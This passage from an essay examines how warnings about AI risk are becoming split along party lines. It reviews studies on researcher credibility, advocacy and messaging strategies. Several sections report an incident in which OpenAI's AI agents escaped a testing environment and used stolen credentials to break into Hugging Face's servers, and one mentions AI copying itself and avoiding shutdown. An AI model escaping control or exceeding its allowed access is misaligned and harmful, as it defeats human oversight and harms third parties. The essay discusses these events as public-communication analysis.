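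The same calculation applies to guilt by association. Suppose a journalist makes the mistake about water, as Karen Hao did with the Chilean data centre, and an alignment researcher gives the warning about extinction. If the listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the two belong to the same circle and are either both reliable or both unreliable, trust in the researcher falls to 44% and belief in the warning ends at 37%. A package could therefore damage researchers' credibility through a claim they never made.

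The result depends on the figures of 95% and 50%, which are invented. If a listener expects even good sources to be wrong a fifth of the time, an error would lower their belief from 38% to 31%, a much smaller drop. Listeners can also judge a source separately on each subject, trusting a researcher on language models but not on water.

### Scientists who take a position

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed each of more than 1,200 American adults a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. According to Eos, the posts represented six levels of advocacy. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that Wilson's credibility did not suffer when he discussed policy options, urged people to act or made one specific recommendation. It fell only when he supported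 building new nuclear power plants.

So advocacy did measurable harm only when it backed one disputed remedy. For AI, the equivalent would be a position that many listeners dislike. Asking for a global treaty exposes a researcher more than asking for more regulation, since most people in both parties want more regulation but most Republican voters would rather the United States act alone than join a treaty. But one post from an unknown scientist is a mild test, and real researchers have public records that opponents can search.

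People may also infer the politics of a scientist who doesn't advocate for anything. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* reports that describing a risk on a controversial subject can affect how people see a scientist's political orientation and credibility. If AI risk becomes controversial in that sense, people could associate careful researchers with a political party even if those researchers recommend nothing.

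Endorsing a candidate damages credibility much more. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Scientific Organizations Making Political Endorsements Can Undermine Public Trust in Scientific Expertise* describes an experiment that the researcher Floyd Zhang ran the following summer to test how the endorsement affected trust in the journal. Zhang recruited 4,260 people whose make-up matched that of the American adult population. Half read about the endorsement and *Nature*'s reasons for it, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

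Among Donald Trump's supporters, the endorsement lowered trust that *Nature* is well informed by 0.85 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread) and trust that it is unbiased by 0.63. Among Biden's supporters, these rose slightly, by 0.11 and 0.05, though the smaller rise could be chance. The drop was larger among people who hadn't expected such an endorsement, as Bayes' rule predicts, because an expected act gives people little new information.

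While the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang also offered participants articles from several sources on how well vaccines worked against new Covid variants. Among Trump supporters, 37.1% of those who had read about the design chose the *Nature* article, compared with 22.9% of those who had read about the endorsement. Distrust over the endorsement therefore extended to medical advice and, much more weakly, to American scientists in general. The journal lost trust without detectably changing anyone's view of Biden or Trump.

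The experiment involved a single encounter, and Zhang doesn't know whether the effects lasted. Zhang thinks that policy advocacy, unlike support for a candidate, doesn't have to damage scientists' credibility, a view consistent with Kotcher's result.

### Warnings about a chatbot's politics

The closest experimental test of a credibility attack used ChatGPT as the source. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans online in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then tried to change each participant's mind over three rounds of conversation.

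Before the conversation, a quarter of participants read nothing and a quarter read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Half of this last group also read true facts about Sam Altman's political donations and remarks, and saw a real photograph of him beside a politician from the party they opposed. Republicans read about his gifts to Democrats, and Democrats read about his gift to Trump's inaugural fund.

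| Before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 1.20 | |
| Warning of partisan bias | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same warning with facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The 28% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Complete changes of mind also fell, from 34.4% of participants with no warning to 22.1% with the strongest one. The general warning, which mentioned no party, made almost no difference. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning did help people resist a chatbot, so the lack of effect here may depend on the wording or the topic.

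The facts about Altman added little to the simple claim of bias, and the difference between the two warnings could be chance. For researchers whose employers or donors spend money on politics, this suggests that most of the damage comes from the belief that a source is on the other side, and less from the details of who paid whom. It also shows how easily an accuser can choose true facts to place the same person in either party.

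Participants who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning, but someone told that a witness is biased also has an honest reason to question the witness harder. The chatbot still kept nearly three quarters of its persuasive effect. The warning reduced that effect about equally among Democrats and Republicans and slightly lowered trust in AI chatbots in general.

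A human researcher may be more or less persuasive than a chatbot. People can check a researcher's record and judge their sincerity, but they may also take the researcher's friends, funders and voting history as signs of partisanship. In the energy-message experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, scientists persuaded people no better than journalists, though neither was labelled with a party.

### Trust in AI researchers and companies

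Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked national samples of American adults to rate AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on 13 statements. Scores run from 1 to 5, with higher scores more favourable. The table shows four of the statements and two measures of how much the ratings depended on respondents' politics.

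| | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Liberals' average rating minus conservatives', all 13 statements | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |
| Share of variation that ideology explains | 2% | 17% | 31% |

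People saw AI scientists as nearly as competent as other scientists but clearly less trustworthy. The distrust was not very political. The gap between liberals and conservatives was a third of the gap for science in general, and it had shrunk from 0.48 the year before. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Walter said that AI had not been politicised in the United States, "at least not yet". *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 2,519 adults that October, likewise found that similar shares of Democrats (48.7%) and Republicans (47.0%) rated AI very or extremely risky for society.

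Both surveys predate the party gaps of 2026, and neither asked about alignment researchers. When asked about AI scientists, most respondents probably pictured the people who build AI. Someone persuaded by alignment researchers' warnings would rate those people poorly on unintended consequences, so low ratings of AI scientists may partly reflect agreement with alignment researchers.

More recent polls cover the institutions where alignment researchers work. In January 2026 the Pew Research Center reported that 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. But Democrats distrusted AI companies more than Republicans did in Pew's February 2026 survey, and The Washington Times (2026) reported a similar split in the Axios Harris poll of company reputations.

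If listeners judge researchers by their workplace, an alignment researcher at a university should lose more trust among Republicans, and one at an AI company more among Democrats. Government researchers would face the same problem. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) found that between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal agencies rose from 26% to 49%, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%.

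Independence seems to help credibility. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reported that 54% of Americans trusted independent scientists a lot or somewhat to make decisions about AI, compared with 41% for state governments and 36% for Congress. Only 13% trusted the heads of AI companies a lot. The network did not break these results down by party, and AI companies helped sponsor the gala where it presented them.

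These loyalties can change. *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States* shows that fifty years ago Republicans trusted scientists more than Democrats did, though overall trust has stayed high and stable since.

### Accusations and replies

Most accusations against alignment researchers concern their motives. In the worked example, a listener who thinks a source would issue a warning whether or not it was true learns nothing from it and stays at 20%. An accusation about motive can therefore lead listeners to disregard a researcher's testimony, but it can't refute an argument they can follow themselves.

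Many alignment researchers work for the companies whose products they warn about. AI ethics researchers suspect that such warnings advertise the products, and others suspect that employees will keep quiet about what they find. Researchers who take these jobs usually reply that they need access to the most capable models to test them. There is little evidence about the direction of any bias, but among the podcast guests Koçak and colleagues studied, those from industry were less likely to be pessimistic about AI. If employment affects what researchers say, it may lead them to understate the danger.

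The charge of regulatory capture is that large companies use fear to obtain rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of doing this through "fear-mongering". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the California safety law the company had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. That answers the simplest version of the charge. A large company could still gain by supporting a mild law to prevent a stricter one, but then the danger to the public would be too little regulation.

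Election spending makes the accusation partisan. Public First, the network that Anthropic backed in the 2026 midterms, can answer that it supported candidates of both parties, but most of the Republicans it supported lost, so its remaining allies are mostly Democrats. Zhang's experiment suggests that openly supporting a candidate poses the greatest risk to a scientific institution's credibility. But a company's political committee isn't a journal, and the committee's advertisements mostly avoided AI, so few voters are likely to have connected them with any researcher.

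Critics also point to alignment researchers' links with effective altruism. The movement's reputation suffered when one of its largest donors, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, went to prison for fraud. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take extinction risk seriously. This created a supply of trained people who found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. A sceptic may therefore conclude that many experts agree only because the same donors paid for their training.

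Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* applies the charge to the large survey of AI researchers by Grace, Stewart and colleagues. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had received money from Effective Altruism Funds, and some researchers suggested that this had influenced how it framed the questions. Katja Grace, the lead researcher, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, and that asking about it doesn't rule out studying other harms. The survey's inconsistent answers are reason enough to treat its percentages with care, regardless of who funded it. A funder also can't dictate how 2,778 researchers answer, though the wording of a question can influence them.

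Calling someone a "doomer" treats a forecast about AI as part of their identity. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that online debate over extinction has become tribal, with each side calling the other names. In its survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the label is poor evidence that someone's concern is unusual. But the sample was small, and experts can agree that researchers should be concerned without thinking disaster is likely.

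Campaigners' methods may also affect researchers' reputations. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that videos on the campaign group ControlAI's YouTube channel had just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator had 1.6 million. Andrea Miotti, the group's founder, said there was a "massive awareness gap" and that much of the public gets its information from creators. That reasonably explains the spending, but viewers who learn about the payment may discount the message, as participants did when they heard that ChatGPT leaned the other way.

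### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Around the start of October OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

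OpenAI and the three former employees give different reasons for the dismissals. The company said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it gave no further details (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

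Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported the individual accounts. Korbak said that OpenAI gave the reason only in conversation, and that it was how Korbak communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking to the press concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model. They feared that the company would use the dismissals to justify restricting outside auditors. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

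Outsiders can't settle this because neither side has published the underlying records. The effect on researchers' credibility could go either way. Listeners who think safety staff are there to reassure the public may trust the three more for having fallen out with their employer, as many in AI ethics trusted Timnit Gebru more after Google fired her. But anyone who believes OpenAI's account will think they mishandled confidential material.

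The researchers still working at OpenAI may be more affected. If employees think they could lose their jobs for criticism, the public learns less when one of them says a model is safe, because they might have said the same about a dangerous one. If the dismissals did discourage staff from speaking up, as the letter claims, the public would have less reason to believe even honest reassurances.

### Measured and predicted losses

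Researchers have measured a loss of trust in *Nature*, in ChatGPT and in a fictional climate scientist who supported nuclear power, as well as low trust in AI scientists in general. None of these studies measured a loss of trust in alignment researchers, and no pollster seems to have asked Democrats and Republicans separately how much they trust those researchers.

The nearest test took place at Harvard in March 2026, when organisers surveyed people before and after a talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the 89 people who completed both surveys gave a median estimate afterwards of a 70% chance of extinction or severe loss of human power if AI development continues unimpeded. This shows that an audience can accept a very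 strong claim from speakers on the subject. But the survey measured belief, not trust in the speakers, and people who attend such a talk are unlike the voters who might reject its speakers as partisans.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which conservative and liberal men and women rated messages as they heard them. A message that began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face incident and ended with catastrophic risk worked with all four groups. This is some evidence that combining the claims does not make the warning sound left-wing to conservatives. But the groups were small, a consultancy ran them, and participants rated a message without having to decide whether they trusted the researchers behind it.

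Other warnings about lost credibility are predictions. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues make a case against extinction messages, but it concerns whether the messages move people to act. A listener can trust a researcher completely and still do nothing, just as many patients trust the doctor who tells them to exercise but don't exercise.

Researchers could test the package's effect directly by showing everyone the same warning about loss of control from the same named alignment researcher, after telling a random half, truthfully, that the researcher also supports a pause on data centres. They would then ask participants how likely they think loss of control is and how much they trust the researcher, and compare Democrats with Republicans. A second version could attribute support for the pause to a different critic of AI, to test for guilt by association.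 If participants' estimates of the likelihood had a standard deviation of about 30 points, the study would need roughly 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point effect. To detect an effect of that size within each party, it would need that many people per group from each party.

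## What could keep evidence about AI from being sorted by party?

Researchers and campaigners can't remove people's reasons for believing what their party believes, but they can change how they present evidence and whom they work with. Most tests of these remedies concern climate change or politics in general. Nobody seems to have tested one on alignment researchers, so how well the remedies would work for AI is partly a guess.

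### Correcting one's own side

People who want the public to take a harm seriously have a reason to exaggerate it, so when they volunteer a fact that weakens their case, it is evidence that they report facts honestly. If a campaigner against data centres says that a chatbot's answer uses a few drops of cooling water rather than a bottle, listeners who already knew the figure have more reason to trust the campaigner's next claim.

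Some listeners believe the exaggerated claim and will trust a speaker less for contradicting it. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm the environment, so an alignment researcher who plays down water use may gain trust among Republicans and lose it among Democrats. The loss should be smaller if the researcher also acknowledges what is true in the complaint, such as the strain on a dry county's water supply.

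Allies may resent being corrected too. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that local campaigns against data centres tend to focus on water use, a problem it calls greatly exaggerated. Minh Nguyen, a climate activist who moved into AI safety, gave water as an example of a subject on which the two groups struggle to agree, in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

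People also have to correct both their allies and their opponents. If safety researchers correct the water figures but never correct an ally who says experts agree that AI will probably kill everyone, listeners can fairly suspect that they correct only the claims they find inconvenient.

### Stating uncertainty in numbers

A forecaster who gives a range makes a claim that others can check later, and a small miss no longer looks like a broken promise. Many experts fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this with 5,780 people in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website. Trust fell only a little, and mostly when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words instead of numbers.

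That result applies better to claims about energy use than to claims about extinction. Estimates of the energy used by a short chatbot answer agree within a factor of two, so a researcher can give a figure with a narrow range. Experts disagree more about extinction risk, and a 2020 review by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that telling audiences that experts disagree tends to have worse effects than giving them error margins. Hiding the disagreement would be riskier still, since any opponent can look it up.

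Evidence may also make people feel less well informed. In the energy-message experiment, Brodeur and colleagues asked participants to rate how well informed they were about AI and the environment. People who had read no message rated themselves at about 49 out of 100, and every message, positive or negative, lowered the rating by about four or five points. The drop may be an improvement if people had been overconfident.

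### Separating findings from demands

Solution aversion is the tendency to doubt a problem because one dislikes its remedy. Researchers may be able to reduce it by publishing measurements and recommendations in separate documents, or by leaving the recommendations to someone else. Readers may still guess at the researchers' politics.

People may also accept a rule without accepting the forecast behind it. In Engagious's first round of focus groups, participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. Across both rounds, conservatives were more willing to accept specific measures than the idea of "more regulation." A researcher who wants companies to report dangerous incidents may therefore not need to convince people about extinction risk first.

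The drawback of leaving out recommendations is that the people who understand a finding best say nothing about what to do with it. Politicians and companies will then draw their own conclusions.

### Messengers who break expectations

When a Democrat warns about data centres and a Republican defends them, listeners learn little they didn't expect. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, tested what happens when a speaker's party and opinion don't match. In September 2025, they had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans choose a political issue, write down their view of it and discuss it with a chatbot for up to four exchanges. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's party and whether it agreed with the participant.

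The table compares the results with those of people whose chatbot belonged to their own party and agreed with them. The warmth gap is how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other, with each feeling rated from 0 to 100. It averaged 47.5 points before the conversations.

| The chatbot | Change in warmth gap | Change in satisfaction (1–5 scale) | Change in willingness to talk again (1–5 scale) |
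|---|---|---|---|
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 | −0.80 | −0.23 |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 | −0.71 | −0.82 |

The change in the last row disappeared when Kim and colleagues counted only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. The other two conversations also made the parties seem closer together on the issue, by 9.6 points when an opponent agreed and 4.6 when an ally disagreed. None of the conversations made participants' own views on the issue more or less extreme.

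These conversations weakened the link people make between opinions and parties without persuading anyone. This suggests that people could keep disagreeing about AI while caring less about which side that puts them on. But almost every effect had disappeared when 1,627 of the participants answered again at least four weeks later. The exception was that people whose own side's chatbot had disagreed with them still saw their party as further from their own view.

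An opponent who unexpectedly agreed made people warmer towards the other party, while an ally who unexpectedly disagreed mainly made them cooler towards their own. Among Republicans, only the agreeing opponent had a reliable effect. Participants liked the disagreeing ally least of all, so people who correct their own side risk being disliked for it.

Other evidence suggests that an unexpected speaker can change beliefs as well as feelings. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs found in a 2018 experiment that corrections about the scientific consensus on climate change persuaded people most when they came from Republicans speaking against their party's interest. For AI, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, written by advocates, reports that Republican policymakers were receptive to warnings from people they saw as on their own side.

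Warnings from surprising speakers can fail to persuade. The firm Engagious expected warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to carry weight in its focus groups because these men run AI companies, but the argument convinced liberals fairly well and not conservatives. When the firm replaced the three men with an account of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers, participants found the future risks much more plausible. The second script had other changes too, and focus groups can't show how large the effect would be among voters.

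### Consensus statements

Many people underestimate how much scientists agree about climate change, so telling them the true figure might change their own beliefs. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports an experiment with 10,527 people. Telling people about the consensus reduced their misperceptions of it by 0.47 standard deviations, which means that the average person who was told had a more accurate picture than about 68% of those who weren't. It changed their beliefs about climate change only slightly.

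Kahan has long criticised this approach, arguing that years of publicity for the climate consensus did not close the partisan divide in the United States. People may accept that scientists agree and conclude that scientists share a political outlook. Experiments also test short messages without the opposing messages that a real campaign would face.

The larger difficulty with AI is that experts agree on less. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field found that 111 experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an agent people may not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. An accurate consensus statement could say that most experts think researchers should be concerned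 about catastrophic risks, but not that most expect a catastrophe.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) studies how messages about scientific consensus affect support for beneficial uses of AI. The messages worked more by changing beliefs among people who doubted that scientists work well together, and more by raising hope among people who trusted them to do so. These results may not carry over to warnings about AI.

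### Moral reframing

Moral reframing means presenting a position in terms of values the audience already holds. *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (Feinberg and Willer, 2013) found that an environmental message about purity and contamination largely eliminated the difference between liberals' and conservatives' attitudes. A message about AI aimed at conservatives might emphasise children, family or human dignity. In the Engagious groups, the claim that AI is dehumanising did much better than the claim that it makes people dumber, though its lead was slightly larger among liberals.

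Reframing an argument for a new audience can also change its conclusion. Conservatives in those groups worried more than liberals about China obtaining advanced chips, so an advocate might present safety as part of competition with China. But competition with China is also the main argument for building AI faster. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked, and most of them supported a binding international agreement, which is closer to what many alignment researchers want. An advocate who gives different audiences incompatible reasons also risks someone comparing recordings and noticing the contradiction.

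### Studies that opponents design together

Ann and Ben, who read the same power company's report on household bills, ended up disagreeing because they trusted the company differently. Suppose they had instead chosen an auditor they both trusted. They agree beforehand that the auditor would give a reassuring report 80% of the time if bills were going to stay the same and 30% of the time if they were going to rise. Both started with a 40% belief in a rise, so a reassuring report would move both to

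(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.20

Neither side could dismiss the result afterwards without breaking the agreement. If they had started with different beliefs, they would still differ, but the same evidence would move them in the same direction.

The adversarial collaboration on AI risk barely changed either group's estimate, which shows how hard this is in practice. Its organisers also looked for near-term events that would change people's minds, such as an independent evaluator finding that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down.

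Without such an agreement, each side can fit new events to what it already thinks. A worried researcher can treat the Hugging Face break-in as a preview of people losing control of AI, and a sceptic can treat it as a security failure that people found and fixed. If both had said in July 2025 what such an incident would mean, their reactions would now be more informative. Joint studies are slow and involve few people, so the public would benefit mainly if both sides announced the result together.

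### One cause or a coalition?

AI safety advocates disagree as much about whom to work with as about what to say. The essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* compares the field to an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth but keeps posting about zoning reform, which makes viewers start to doubt the asteroid. Its writer accepts that AI safety has to engage in politics over computing power, licensing and treaties, but wants safety organisations to take no position on other subjects, prominent individuals to keep their other causes to themselves, and the movement to recruit champions in both parties.

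One critic of the essay argues that people worried about AI should have joined the left, which already distrusts corporations, instead of courting both parties. The critic says fewer of them would then have gone to work for AI companies. The essayist answers that much of the left thinks AI doesn't work, so the allies would disagree on the central fact.

Supporters of a broad coalition think the single-issue approach appeals to too few people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, wants advocates to use the concerns of parents and people worried about data centres to introduce the larger danger. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will legislate on AI anyway,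 and that organised groups will shape the result. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports message tests on 1,063 people that support focusing on nearer harms.

A coalition against data centres could include conservatives. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that 53% of conservative Republicans opposed data centres in their area, compared with 44% of moderate Republicans. Opponents stalled or blocked at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026.

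But people who oppose the same building may want different things. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes construction unions, whose members build the centres, at odds with white-collar workers who fear AI. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, support local opposition but worry that it hides a larger problem, the concentration of power in AI companies. (This Sanders is Nathan, not the senator.)

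In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues against building a popular movement. Useful rules change as the technology does, but movements find it hard to drop a demand. Broader complaints about technology companies could take over the movement. If politicians discover that donors created it, they may dismiss the genuine public support that already exists. Leicht thinks 99 senators voted against blocking state AI laws in 2025 because they believed the opposition to the block was real. Leicht prefers small groups with their own causes, such as the youth organisation Encode, which has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

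Leicht also warns that the public will judge careful researchers by a movement's worst members. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted in the public chat group of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack.

None of these strategies has much of a track record. According to *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, almost no major safety organisation has tried coalition-building, and PauseAI was long the only exception its writer knew of. PauseAI's American branch admits people with any worry about AI if they support its proposed solution. This seems a workable compromise, because allies can share a demand without vouching for each other's facts. A safety researcher could campaign with opponents of data centres for compulsory incident reports and still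 say that the opponents' figures for water use are wrong. Correcting them publicly protects the researcher's accuracy better than silence would, though some listeners will still judge the researcher by these allies.

### Taking a party's side

Some advocates think staying neutral between the parties gives up too much. A party that adopts a cause brings it votes, staff and donors, while a cause that offends neither party may not interest either one. The LessWrong post *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) argues that adopting a popular issue makes a politician look better without making the issue look worse. For example, many right-wing commentators agreed with Bernie Sanders when he opposed Flock's surveillance cameras. But the post's examples are chosen to fit the argument. Concern about the climate was also popular in both parties before Democratic leaders became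 its main champions and Republican voters turned away.

The 2026 midterms made the partisan route look more attractive. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), published the next day, reported that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. Hashim expected a strong law on advanced AI within months. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would still need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber, which means 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks Trump might sign anyway, because losing could make him rethink his advisers' line on AI.

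The main argument against relying on one party is that the other can undo its work. Biden's order on AI lasted less than 15 months. Laws are harder to reverse, but it can be done. Democrats passed large subsidies for clean energy without a Republican vote in 2022, and Republicans cut many of them back in 2025. The Affordable Care Act, a health law Democrats also passed alone, survived a repeal attempt in 2017, when millions of people had insurance through it. Rules on testing AI models would have few beneficiaries to defend them, because people wouldn't notice the catastrophes the rules had prevented.

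In *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, Herd (2026) proposes supporting candidates who are worried about AI in both parties' primaries, as a way to gain a party's power without choosing a party. Herd expects every nominee to talk cautiously about AI by the general election, so voters can use the primaries to pick someone who means it. A commenter replied that few people vote on AI, citing a poll in which 51% either didn't care which party was better on AI or saw no difference.

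### Two questions on air

Suppose a radio presenter asks an alignment researcher whether AI is "boiling the oceans". Taken literally, the answer is no. Heating the oceans to boiling point would take roughly 5 × 10²⁶ joules, and data centres used about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ joules of electricity in 2025, so at that rate it would take them about 300 million years. But the presenter is asking whether AI does serious environmental damage, and worried listeners would take a joke about physics as contempt.

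A better answer is that a short chatbot reply uses about a third of a watt-hour, and that all data centres, including those that run email and video, used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025. The researcher should add that this use is growing fast, strains grids and can raise bills in some places. A researcher who works for an AI company should say so, because the reassuring part of the answer suits the employer.

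On extinction, the researcher could say that nobody can measure the chance, that the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey put it at 5%, and that a group of very accurate forecasters put it below 1%. The researcher could then give a personal estimate and name a result that would change it. Describing the Hugging Face break-in would make the danger easier to picture, as long as the researcher explains that it shows AI agents getting past controls, not how likely extinction is. If the presenter asks what the government should do, the researcher could suggest one specific rule, such as mandatory incident reports, and say that this is a personal opinion.

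Asking the two questions together invites listeners to accept or reject both claims together. The researcher can point out that neither claim depends on the other, since an AI system that used hardly any electricity could still escape human control, and a perfectly obedient one could still overload a local grid. The station may later broadcast only one of the answers, so each must be accurate on its own.
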